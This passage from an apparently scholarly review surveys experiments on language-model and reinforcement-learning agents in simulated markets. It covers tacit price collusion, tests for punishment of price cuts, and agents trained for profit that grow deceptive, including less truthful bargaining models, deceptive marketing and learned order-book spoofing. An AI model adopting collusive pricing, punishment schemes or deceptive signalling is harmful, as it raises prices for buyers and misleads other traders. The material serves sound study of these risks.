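Keppo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, in the market of Calvano and colleagues. The prompt stated the discount factor, either 0.95 or 0. They ran each pairing 10 times and stopped a run once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

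| Sellers | Average price | Rise above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both care only about current profit | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one cares only about current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one uses a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 21% |

These results mostly match the theory's predictions, although prices fell only part of the way when one seller was impatient. The explicit discount factor of 0 probably explains why patience mattered here but not in the test by Fish and colleagues, whose wording expressed only a mild preference for early profit.

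Keppo and colleagues also conclude that more sellers break up collusion, but they compare every price with the Nash price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers enter. Recalculating it from the demand formula gives a different result:

| Patient sellers | Price reached | Nash price for that number | Rise | Rise as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 36% |
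| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 3% |

Three sellers charged almost exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. With five sellers, prices never settled. The 1.51 figure is the average of the lowest price in the final period, so the five sellers' average price was probably even higher. Coordination took longer with more sellers, but prices did not become competitive.

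Keppo and colleagues also report that a Q-learning rival prevents a language model from sustaining a high price. Prices never settled, and the lowest final price averaged 1.51 against a Q-learner that had stopped learning and 1.58 against one that was still learning. This may be because the Q-learners were poorly trained. Their exploration faded a thousand times faster than in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, so they tried only about 250 random prices in total. They had also trained with other Q-learners, and switching partners initially disrupts play even between two Q-learners.

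### A newer model and an instruction not to collude

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. They report that the main result held, because prices were highest when both sellers were patient and had the same information. But these sellers charged an average of 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that many buyers left the market. Differences between sellers brought prices closer to the monopoly level and so probably raised their joint profit. If both sellers charged exactly the average price, their profit index would be only about 0.14 when they were alike, compared with about 0.97 when one was impatient (average price 2.00) and about 0.83 when one could not see its rival's prices (average price 2.09).

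Adding an instruction to avoid collusion lowered GPT-5-mini's prices to between 1.03 and 1.05 in three of four pairings, close to the unit cost of 1, and to 1.44 in the pairing with unequal information. Independent sellers seeking profit would not price so close to cost, because a seller facing a rival at 1.05 could more than triple its profit by charging 1.30. The models seem to have stopped pursuing profit, so a firm would have little reason to keep using the instruction.

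Other experiments found such instructions much less effective. A prohibition in the prompt did not reduce market division in *Institutional AI*. Huang and colleagues also gave sellers no explicit channel for coordination, and report that warnings often failed when collusion was still profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it. One possible reason is that a seller setting a single price has an obvious way to comply, by charging less, while a firm that has withdrawn from the market for one of two goods may not classify its specialisation as collusion.

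### Markets that mix different companies' models

If many sellers use the same model, a bias in that model affects all their prices at once. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this case theoretically for two sellers that delegate pricing to one pre-trained model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested what happens when sellers use different models.

In September 2026, Lee ran markets of four sellers with the cheapest model from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's flash model. All four used as little reasoning as their settings allowed. The prompt was a shortened version of the first instructions of Fish and colleagues and included 20 periods of history. Lee tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

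| Models in the market | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
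| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Four GPT sellers mostly drifted to prices so high that they lost buyers, so their low score does not indicate competition. GPT also kept most mixed markets from settling.

On average, mixed markets were not significantly less profitable for sellers than single-model ones (0.31 compared with 0.40). The market with one seller of each model was an exception, but after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, its difference from the single-model average was significant on only one of two tests. The other mixed-market results are less certain, but they fit a simple explanation based on how the models price. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 periods and then almost stopped changing them. Prices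 in markets with Gemini therefore tended to start higher and settle higher. DeepSeek sellers undercut more readily and pulled Claude's prices down before Claude stopped adjusting them.

The sellers' high prices look more like a failure to experiment than collusion backed by punishment. After period 30, Gemini sellers that a rival had newly undercut lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Sellers also had a strong incentive to undercut, since one that charged 1.50 while the other three held the monopoly price would increase its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. In four of the Gemini-only runs, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, although any one of them could have earned about 16 times as much by charging 1.80. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

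### Who gains when the models differ

In every market with two models, one model earned significantly more than the other. DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices but gained less than the two models that followed its prices down and settled slightly below them. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and this small gap gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. Lee states that the same ranking appeared in the market with one seller of each model, but Claude narrowly beat DeepSeek there (0.16 to 0.12).

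The leader did better when Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one. In the run they describe in detail, the larger model kept its price steady while the smaller one tried different prices. Once the smaller model had settled at about 1.80, the larger one moved to 1.75, which would give it about 15% more profit than its rival. A model that leads prices up can therefore still earn more than its follower if it later undercuts it.

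The two studies disagree less about the effect of variety among sellers than their conclusions suggest. Keppo and colleagues found that differences in goals and information lowered prices, while a difference in model size did not. Lee gave every seller the same goal and information and varied only the model. Where the results do conflict, differences in design could explain it. DeepSeek sellers in groups of four set prices of 1.63 in Keppo and colleagues' study and 1.51 in Lee's, but Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model with 100 periods of history, while Lee used a different model with reasoning switched off and 20 periods of history. Keppo and colleagues also stopped runs once prices converged, while Lee let every run continue to the end.

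### The software around the model

How a seller's software uses a model can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two set-ups in a market with identical products, where competition should push prices close to cost. In the first, based on Fish and colleagues' experiment, the model saw the full recent history, including the rival's prices, and chose a price in every period. In the second, it saw a summary of its own profits and chose probabilities for different prices, which the software used for the next 25 periods.

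Two sellers with the first set-up kept prices high, while two with the second moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues explain that a full price history makes it easy to recognise and maintain a shared high price. With only a summary of profits, a failed attempt at a high price looks unprofitable, and the model shifts towards lower prices. This fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that hiding a rival's prices weakens collusion. But the two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributes.

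Prices could also stay high when the sellers had different set-ups. In one pairing, a seller with the first set-up kept its price high while its rival, which could not see that price, learned how far to undercut it. The first seller occasionally lowered its price briefly to win buyers, then raised it back to the high level. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost in this cycle, although they never settled on a common price.

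Both set-ups also earned more than standard learning programs when the number of periods was limited, because those programs needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to reach competitive prices when they played each other. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. A firm whose rivals use slow learners therefore has a reason to adopt a language model even if the model never colludes.

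## What does reinforcement learning teach language models that compete in a market?

Reinforcement learning can adjust a language model's weights according to the profits the model earns. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models this way in the market used by Calvano and colleagues, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Some of the models reached high prices, and Tran and Yu then tested whether the threat of punishment kept those prices high. What a model learned depended on the rival it trained with and the prices it happened to try.

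### Copying a market to test for punishment

Language models give partly random answers, so a rival's price may fall after a forced cut for reasons unrelated to the cut. Tran and Yu deal with this by running the same market twice:

1. They stop a running market and copy everything in it, including the price history, each agent's notes and the random seeds that will shape the agents' later answers.
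2. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for a single period, either by 10% or to the price that would earn it the most in that period.
3. Both markets continue with the same seeds, so the agents give the same answers until the cut changes what they read.
4. They take the difference between the rival's prices in the two markets and divide it by the size of the cut. A result of 1 means that the rival matched the cut in full, and 0 means that it did not respond.

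Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one cuts to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, its response is 0.18 ÷ 0.18 = 1. The cut raises the first seller's profit from 0.328 to 0.367 for one period. In the next period, the seller returns to 1.81 while its rival charges 1.63, and its profit drops to 0.230. With a discount factor of 0.95, the seller gains 0.039 from the cut and then loses a discounted 0.093, a net loss of about 24% of one period's Nash profit. If the rival had ignored the cut, the seller would have gained 18% of that profit.

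In this example, even a rival that cares only about current profit would match about 43% of the price cut, and the cut would break even. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than such a rival's and the cut is not profitable.

The shared seeds worked well for models that the researchers ran on their own machines. When the researchers copied a market without forcing a cut, these models gave identical answers in both versions 94% to 98% of the time. Models reached through OpenAI's servers did so only 23% to 45% of the time, which adds noise but not bias to the estimates for those models.

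Three kinds of control help interpret the results. Some agents value only current profit, so they have no reason to give up profit now to punish a rival for a later benefit. If they produce the same pattern as the other agents, the pattern is not evidence of collusion. Tran and Yu also change the units, for instance by multiplying all amounts of money by ten. In any equilibrium, competitive or collusive, sellers would also multiply their prices by ten, and the price index would stay the same. A change in the index therefore suggests that the agent follows a fixed rule about numbers. In a simulated financial market, they vary the amount of random trading for the same purpose.

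Finally, they ran the test on agents known to punish. Q-learners in the pricing market responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was instructed to hold the monopoly price and answer undercutting with a period at the Nash price. Its response was 1.72 times the size of the initial cut. In both cases the initial cut lost money. The test worked less well in the financial market when traders could see only the total of all orders. Traders instructed to punish reacted to random noise, and their response to a real deviation was too small to detect. A finding of no punishment is therefore weaker evidence when rivals' actions are hidden.

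### What each training partner taught

Most of the training runs applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The model played the same market in eight parallel sessions of 16 periods. The credit for each price was the profit in that period plus the discounted profit from the rest of the session. Training made a price more likely if its credit was above the average across the eight sessions. Before training, the model typically charged 8.60, lost almost all its customers and ignored its rival.

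In self-play, where both sellers were copies of the model, prices fell to about the Nash level within 50 rounds of training. The model ended up charging 1.50, which was 0.50 above its cost, in all but 2 of 8,000 test prices, and did not respond when a rival cut its price. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, the model still added only 0.50 to its cost, although the competitive markup was now 4.73, and its profit fell to 11% of the Nash level. Because a copy never undercuts systematically, the model had no occasion to learn that its rival's price matters.

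In self-play in the financial market, two copies of the model learned to order exactly the number that the prompt gave as the asset's value. With plenty of random trading, these orders were restrained, and the traders earned 1.15 times the Nash profit, about as much as a cartel would. But this may not have been collusion, because the model placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader, and a version trained only for current profit learned to do the same. With less random trading, the same rule produced orders far more aggressive than competitive ones.

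The next partner was a scripted tit-for-tat seller, which opened at the monopoly price and then copied the model's last price. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model learned to hold the monopoly price in all three runs, while a version trained only for current profit cut its price to the Nash level. Tran and Yu then paired the trained model with a copy of itself. Both sellers charged 2.00, which was twice their cost and slightly more than the monopoly price. When either seller was forced to cut its price, the other did not respond, so the cut was profitable. The model had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish, because tit-for-tat never cuts first and the model had never faced a rival that did.

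The third partner was a scripted cheater. It charged the monopoly price for the first two periods, then cut that price by 10% to 25% in about half of the periods. Only a price war would stop the cuts. If the model answered a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the cheater's price, the cheater would make no cuts for the next ten periods. The model didn't learn this in any of nine runs, and instead learned to copy the cheater's last price. This raises its profit immediately, because the cheater has often returned to the monopoly price by then and the model undercuts it.

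The table shows the first run of each kind, with the trained model facing a copy of itself. The last column is in units of one period's Nash profit and covers nine periods.

| Training | Price | Profit (Nash = 1) | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Against tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Against the cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
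| Against the cheater, current profit only | 1.50 | 1.04 | 0.03 | −0.17 |

A seller that cuts its price from about the Nash level loses money even if its rival does nothing, so the losses at a price of 1.50 are not signs of punishment.

### Equal profits, but only one pair enforces them

The models trained against tit-for-tat and against the cheater earn nearly the same when each meets its own copy, because profits depend only on the prices charged, and both pairs charge 2.00 in almost every period. The pairs would respond differently to a price cut, but neither makes one unprompted. A statistical analysis of the price records could not tell the pairs apart, since the prices hardly vary. When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, both again charged 2.00. A cut by the tit-for-tat-trained seller lost 0.49 of a period's Nash profit, because the other seller matched it, while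 a cut by the cheater-trained seller gained 0.40.

Copies of the cheater-trained model held a high price in seven of the nine runs, and a 10% cut lost money in four of those seven. In two of the four the loss was only 0.06, and in one of these two the cut was profitable when the researchers repeated the test. The results are so close because cutting from 2.00 to 1.80 gains 0.395 in the first period, and the rival's matching cut costs 0.434 in the next. If each seller keeps copying the other's last price, the two then take turns at being cheaper. The seller that made the first cut loses 0.18 if this continues forever, but gains 0.20 over the test's nine periods because the ninth is one of its gains. The number of runs in which a cut lost money therefore depends partly on how many periods the test counts.

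Price cuts of 20% lost money in all seven pairs. Cuts of 5% or less were profitable in the enforcing pairs that the researchers describe in most detail, even though the rival matched them, because a price of 2.00 is above the monopoly level and both sellers earn more when they lower it slightly. Those pairs are therefore not in equilibrium. In the remaining two runs, the copies ended up pricing at or below cost. In one of them, each copy responded to a low price with a lower one, although this model had behaved like the others during training.

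The model trained against a cheater also copies price rises in full, so it is following tit-for-tat rather than reacting specifically to cheating. Tran and Yu call its behavior enforcement because it makes large price cuts unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. That seems right, and it complicates economists' debate over whether high prices are enforced or a by-product of learning, because here the enforcement is itself a by-product. Training rewarded the model for exploiting a cheater, and the habit it learned also deterred undercutting when the model played against a copy of itself, as it might if competing firms used the same software.

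Further training did not strengthen the habit. After 50 more rounds against copies of itself, the model from the first run still matched a price cut at once, but the exchange of cuts that followed now died out gradually, and a 10% cut gained 0.08.

### Why the price war was hardly ever tried

A price war against the cheater would have been more profitable than matching the cheater's price. A war costs 27% of a period's Nash profit, but responding to every cheat with one earns about 5% more over a session. Fighting a single war early in a session, instead of matching, would have raised the credit for that response by about one period's Nash profit, a reward large enough and soon enough for GRPO to detect.

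But GRPO can only compare prices that the model tries. In each of the nine runs, the model responded to cheating about 40,000 times, and between 5 and 23 of those responses were price wars. When the model responds the same way in all eight sessions of a group and earns the same in each, no session is above average, so the weights do not change.

Matching a rival's price is much easier to discover than starting a price war, because the prompt displays the rival's last price and language models tend to copy numbers they have just read. The price needed for a war appears nowhere in the prompt. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34", which is low enough for a war against any cheat. In at least 97% of sessions, 16 of 19 trained versions of the model then opened at exactly that price, rather than waiting for a rival to cut its price. Including the line during training did not help either.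 The model undercut from the start, so the cheater had no monopoly price to undercut, and the model settled near the Nash price.

Larger models are no more likely to try a war before training. Qwen3-32B matched 15.6% of the cheater's cuts, but the four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters together waged only 2 wars in 31,543 answers. Proximal policy optimisation, a different training method that can still adjust the weights when every session in a group has the same outcome, also taught the model to match the cuts in all three runs.

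When Q-learners, which explore at random, could choose war prices, 49 of 50 did learn to wage the price war, but they needed three million periods, about 30 times as many as the language models had. With roughly as much practice as the language models, only 1 in 50 learned it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also reports that Q-learning needs extensive exploration to reach collusion, and that some neural-network pricing programs, which are not language models, reach it faster in a subset of runs.

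### Forcing the war into training

To check that a lack of exploration was the obstacle, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war and updated the weights as if the model had chosen it. In all four runs, the model learned to respond with price wars. It rarely chose one itself in the first 70 to 90 rounds, but by the end it chose one in 30% to 58% of the responses that weren't replaced. In the first run, the cheater cut its price 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8, and the model's profit rose from 1.30 to 1.40 times the Nash level.

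Variations on the experiment support this explanation. When the researchers forced the price wars but left them out of the training updates, the model did not learn to wage them. When they forced the low price at moments when nobody had cheated, the model did not learn to answer cheating with a price war. When they replaced the forced war with random prices, some of them low enough to count as a war, the model learned this response in two of three runs, and more slowly.

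The models mostly learned behavior tied to the circumstances of training. When paired with copies of themselves, all four again settled at about 2.00, a price the cheater never charged. In two runs, the copies fought price wars mainly after a cut from the monopoly price, as in training. In a third, they did so only early in a session, apparently because the prompt gives the period number and training sessions had lasted 16 periods. These three pairs responded to a 10% cut from their usual price only by matching it once, and the cut was profitable. Only the fourth pair also fought price wars after cuts from its usual price, and every cut the researchers tried against it lost money.

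Learning to punish did not make cartels between copies more common, and it sometimes led to low prices instead. Copies enforced a high price in one of four runs with forced wars, compared with four of nine without them. In one run with fewer forced wars, the copies cut their prices slightly from 2.00 and then fell into a price war at or below cost in all 40 test sessions. In two runs with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the model also learned to fight price wars, and its copies' prices drifted down to about the Nash price or below it.

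These counts are small. Four successes in nine runs are compatible with a true rate from 14% to 79%. Other small models trained against the same cheater enforced a high price in three of nine runs, and some of the enforcing pairs abandoned their high price when the currency changed. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and trained for about 100,000 periods in markets with two sellers. The cheater was also hard to learn from, because a price slightly too high to count as a price war earned nothing extra. A rival that responded gradually might have let the model learn the price war step by step.

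Training methods that account for the other agent's learning may also do better than plain GRPO. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used one such method, Advantage Alignment, to train a 7-billion-parameter model in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The resulting agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and defected against agents that always defect. In a market, such an agent could support a cartel without having encountered a scripted cheater, but the study's games did not involve pricing.

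### Q-learners and models without training

Tran and Yu also ran their test on Q-learners and on language models that only followed a prompt. In the pricing market, the Q-learners cut their prices whether a rival had raised its price or lowered it, as Epivent and Lambin had found.

In the financial market, Q-learners closed 86% of the gap between competitive and cartel trading, but did not respond when a rival traded more aggressively. Learners that valued only current profit traded even less, so the threat of punishment cannot explain the low trading. The cause is the over-pruning that Dou and co-authors described. When there was little random trading, the Q-learners did respond, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

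Prompted language models rarely punished other agents. In 140 tests on traders without instructions to punish, only 2 responses were significantly above zero, about as many as chance would produce. Of nine prompted models in the pricing market, only GPT-5.2 punished. Several of the other eight wrote about price wars in their notes but never waged one. Rescaling the currency tenfold changed the price index of most of these eight, which suggests that their high prices came from habits in choosing numbers.

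One of these experiments weakens the evidence from Fish and colleagues that GPT-4 punished price cuts. Under the same protocol, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, followed its rival's previous price about twice as strongly as GPT-4 had, even though it was told to maximise only current profit.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, matched price cuts almost exactly. Tran and Yu ran eight sessions of 100 periods, using the protocol of Fish and colleagues and a high reasoning setting. When one seller cut its price by 10%, the other lowered its price by 1.01 times the cut, compared with 0.37 times for a seller that maximises only current profit. The model was following its written plans, one of which was to match a cut in the next round but not go below it. Tran and Yu rebuilt one session, in which both sellers had settled at 1.81, with the same history and plans but with current profit as the only objective.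 The response fell to 0.40 times the cut, so the model followed its written rule only when future profit counted.

Even so, GPT-5.2 settled at cartel-like prices in only two of the eight sessions. In another it settled above the monopoly price, and in two others prices were still falling at the end. Average profit was 14% above the Nash level, but with only eight sessions, this difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

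GPT-5.2 is far larger than any model that Tran and Yu trained, and it already matches price cuts without further training. If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model already tries, as their results suggest, then training a model of that size to maximize profit could produce enforcement more readily than training Qwen3-0.6B did. None of these studies tested this.

### Other models trained for profit

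Optimisation can also act on a model's instructions instead of its weights. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automated search for more profitable prompts led to steadier tacit collusion, which carried over to similar markets outside the search. The resulting prompts included rules about keeping a stable discount relative to the rival, avoiding equal prices and finding the limits of the market. Tran and Yu saw steady high prices in pairs of agents both with and without punishment, so testing whether such rules deter price cuts would require forcing one agent to cut its price and observing the other's response.

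High prices can also come from a reward for stability. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated five firms selling the same product at a unit cost of 1. With some language models, the firms undercut each other until most went bankrupt. The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model against fixed copies of the untrained model, with a reward based on the health of the market. They also instructed the trained firm to hold a stable price above cost. Its price settled near 2.00, and the survival rate of competing firms without these instructions rose from 0% to 68%. The instructions and the reward both favoured this pricing, so it was not emergent.

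Several other studies train one side of a negotiation. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, rewarded a seller for its economic results with several buyers. The seller learned to open with prices that anchor the discussion and to probe for the buyers willing to pay most. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports that a trained seller with 30 billion parameters extracted more profit from buyers than general-purpose models with over a trillion. Both studies are evidence that training for profit works well when the trained behaviour raises profit within a negotiation. They do not test whether competing sellers restrain each other.

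*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) varied the training partner, as Tran and Yu did. A buyer and a seller made simultaneous offers and exchanged messages for up to six rounds, and each had a private limit beyond which a deal would lose it money. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in one role against a fixed, untrained opponent, or in both roles at once. Training the seller alone moved the price in its favour by 35% to 47% of the gap between the two limits, depending on the algorithm. With the 47% shift, buyers on average paid more than their limit.

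Training both roles together produced a split that favoured the seller. It also made deals less frequent and cut the two sides' combined gains by as much as 14% of what was available. Self-play therefore did not teach pricing models or bargaining models to protect their joint profit.

The bargaining models also became less honest, although their reward depended only on profit. Another language model rated how truthful each informed agent was about its own limit, from 0 to 4. The score fell by up to 0.72 for trained sellers and by 0.35 for trained buyers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar side effect in simulated advertising, where optimising models for sales raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

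## Why do agents rewarded only for winning learn to deceive each other?

Miceli-Barone and co-authors trained bargaining models with a reward that depended only on profit, and the models became less truthful. A small betting game shows how this can happen and why deception can survive even when the opponent also learns.

### A bluffing game

Two players compete for a pot of 1. The bettor has a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, and only the bettor knows which. It can check, in which case the winning hand takes the pot, or it can bet 1. If it bets, the caller either folds, which gives the bettor the pot, or matches the bet and sees the hand.

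A bettor that never bluffs earns 0.5 on average, because the caller learns to fold whenever it sees a bet. A bettor that always bets also earns 0.5. The caller then learns to call every time, so the bettor gains 2 with a winning hand and loses 1 with a losing one. The bettor does best by bluffing with half of its losing hands:

- Two thirds of bets then come from winning hands. A call gains 2 a third of the time and loses 1 otherwise, so it earns 0 on average, the same as folding.
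- If the caller calls half the bets, a bluff gains 1 half the time and loses 1 half the time. It also averages 0, the same as checking with a losing hand.
- A bet with a winning hand gains 1 if the caller folds and 2 if it calls, or 1.5 on average. Half of all hands win, so the bettor earns 0.75 overall.

These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The bluffs themselves earn nothing on average, but they benefit the bettor by making the caller willing to call when the bettor has a winning hand.

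The only reward here is chips, although some researchers have given agents an explicit bonus for deceiving. If an untrained caller folds 80% of the time, a bluff earns 0.6 on average and a check with a losing hand earns nothing, so training makes bluffs more common. The caller then earns more by calling, so it calls more often and bluffs become less profitable. The bluffing and calling frequencies may cycle for a long time, but if both players are no-regret learners, their average play approaches the equilibrium. Agents can therefore learn to bluff without memory or any weight on future reward. Even the no-swap-regret sellers that cannot hold prices far above the Nash level would learn to bluff.

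After a bet, the caller lowers their estimate of the chance that the bettor has a losing hand from one half to one third. When the bettor is bluffing, this moves the estimate away from the truth, so the bluff is deception in Sobel's sense.

### When listeners stop believing

Suppose the bettor could also say "I have a winning hand" at no cost. It would gain by saying this with any hand, so the caller would learn to ignore the claim. Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send, are not binding and cannot be checked. When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, cheap talk gives the listener no useful information.

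Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when interests are only partly opposed. For example, a garage might know how much work a car needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The customer wants to order exactly that amount, and the garage wants to sell 0.1 more. If the customer believed exact figures, the garage would overstate them. In the most informative equilibrium, the garage says only "minor" when the car needs less than 0.3 and "major" otherwise. The customer orders the average for each case, 0.15 or 0.65. A garage whose car needs exactly 0.3 would like to sell 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word. If the garage wanted to sell at least 0.25 more than the car needs, the customer would learn nothing.

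In this model, conflicting interests lead to vague messages rather than lasting deception, because a rational listener already allows for the speaker's motives. Deception can last if the signal is usually informative, as a bet in poker is. A player that called every bet would stop the bluffs but would also pay off every winning hand. Lies can also last if the listener cannot check them, or adapts more slowly than the deceiver or not at all.

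Chelărescu considers settings that mix cooperation and competition more open to deception than purely cooperative or purely competitive ones. This fits cheap talk, because partners with identical goals gain nothing by lying and pure opponents have no reason to listen to each other. It does not hold for actions with consequences, such as bets in poker, a purely competitive game where bluffing works.

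### Robots that stopped signalling food

Simple agents can deceive. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated groups of ten robots, each controlled by a neural network with just 30 connections. The arena held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each moment near food and lost one for each moment near poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see.

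The researchers copied the programs of the most successful fifth of the robots, with random changes, into the next generation, and repeated this for 500 generations. The robots did not learn during their lifetimes. Selection for a high score played the same part as reward does in reinforcement learning.

The robots' signals depended on how the researchers selected them. Honest signals evolved when groups of identical robots competed against other groups. In 12 of 20 repeats the robots lit up mainly near the food, and in the other eight mainly near the poison. When the researchers selected unrelated robots for their individual scores, the robots tended to light up far from the food in all 20 repeats. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, so a robot at the food gained if others stayed away. Robots still moved towards blue light in 17 of these 20 repeats.

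*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) reports a follow-up experiment that supports an explanation for why the robots kept following the light. The researchers first forced robots to flash at random. Robots that had found food stayed there, so the area around it soon became the brightest, and the others evolved to approach the light. When the researchers let the flashing evolve as well, robots soon began to stop flashing near food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% never flashed there.

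The light never became completely uninformative, however. As it became a poorer guide to food, robots followed it less, so a robot that lit up near food lost less to competitors. The pressure to hide the food therefore weakened. At the end, 11% of robots still lit up more than half the time they were near food.

These robots probably misled others as well as concealing the food. In the 2007 experiment, groups of unrelated, individually selected robots did worse than similar groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. Concealment alone would have made the lights useless, not harmful, so some robots probably followed the light to the wrong place. It is unclear how long this would have lasted, because attraction to the light was still falling in the final 200 generations. The light away from food could be a remnant of the random flashing of early generations, if selection acted mainly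 against light near food. *After 150 years of watching* cites the robots as a sign that functional deception can emerge at low levels of complexity, and suggests comparing how complex or how general deception is, not just whether it occurs.

### Misleading orders in simulated markets

Traders on an exchange can post limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell at a stated price. These stay in a public list, the order book, until somebody accepts them or the trader cancels them. Spoofing means posting orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them, usually to create a false impression of demand or supply. It is illegal in the United States.

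Spoofing can work because the order book is usually informative. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas measured this in Nasdaq data from April 2023. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived 0.525 times per second when most of the shares quoted at the best prices were in buy orders, and 0.060 times per second when most were in sell orders. A trader who wants to sell can therefore hope to attract buyers by posting a large buy order first.

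Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a Q-learning program would discover spoofing by itself. The program traded in a simulated market with 1,000 ordinary traders, who ignored the order book, and ten fast traders, who used it to predict prices. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. It could buy immediately, post a buy order slightly below the current price, refresh or cancel such orders, sell, or do nothing, and none of these actions is improper in itself.

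A restricted version that could neither post waiting orders nor cancel them earned an average of $405 a day. With the full set of actions and waiting orders of 1,500 shares, the program earned about $121,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, a detector that Byrd had trained on a hand-written spoofing program gave the full program's behaviour an average score of 0.755 across order sizes and the restricted version a score of almost 0.

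The learner misled the fast traders, who lost far more than it gained. Nine of them lost an average of $547,000 a day each, and the tenth, which had the quickest connection, lost $101,000. The learner received only 2% of the total, which was about $5.0 million. Nearly all the rest went to the ordinary traders, who gained because the fast traders were now trading on false signals. With orders of 2,500 shares, the fast traders' total losses rose to $7.0 million even though the learner's profit fell to $62,000.

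The result depends on the market, though the program needs no concept of deceit. Byrd had already confirmed that a hand-written spoofing strategy made money there using the same actions, so the learner only had to find the right sequence. The fast traders also appear to have followed fixed rules, and traders that learned might have stopped trusting the order book. Spoofing may not account for all of the extra profit. When Byrd used the detector to steer the learner away from spoofing, the learner still earned about $20,000 a day. But the fast traders still lost heavily to it, which suggests that the detector missed some misleading orders.

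Cartea and colleagues proved their result mathematically, so it does not depend on one program's quirks. Their trader posts offers to buy and sell, and maximises expected wealth minus a penalty for holding too many or too few shares. Although they did not give it a spoofing action, they proved that, under certain market conditions, its best strategy includes posting a large order on one side of the book and then trading on the other. For every stock they examined, those conditions held for some size of the penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more often the best strategy involves spoofing, because the trader is penalised less if a misleading order is accepted by accident.

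In some cases the trader wants someone to accept the large order, so that it can quickly resell the shares while the book still looks full of buyers. Such an order misleads others, but it may not meet the legal definition of spoofing, which requires an intention to cancel. The weak point of the analysis is that it treats other traders' reactions as fixed. Buyers arrive more often when waiting buy orders outweigh waiting sell orders, but both may be responses to the same good news. If so, a false order would attract fewer buyers than a genuine one.

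### Feigned interest in negotiations

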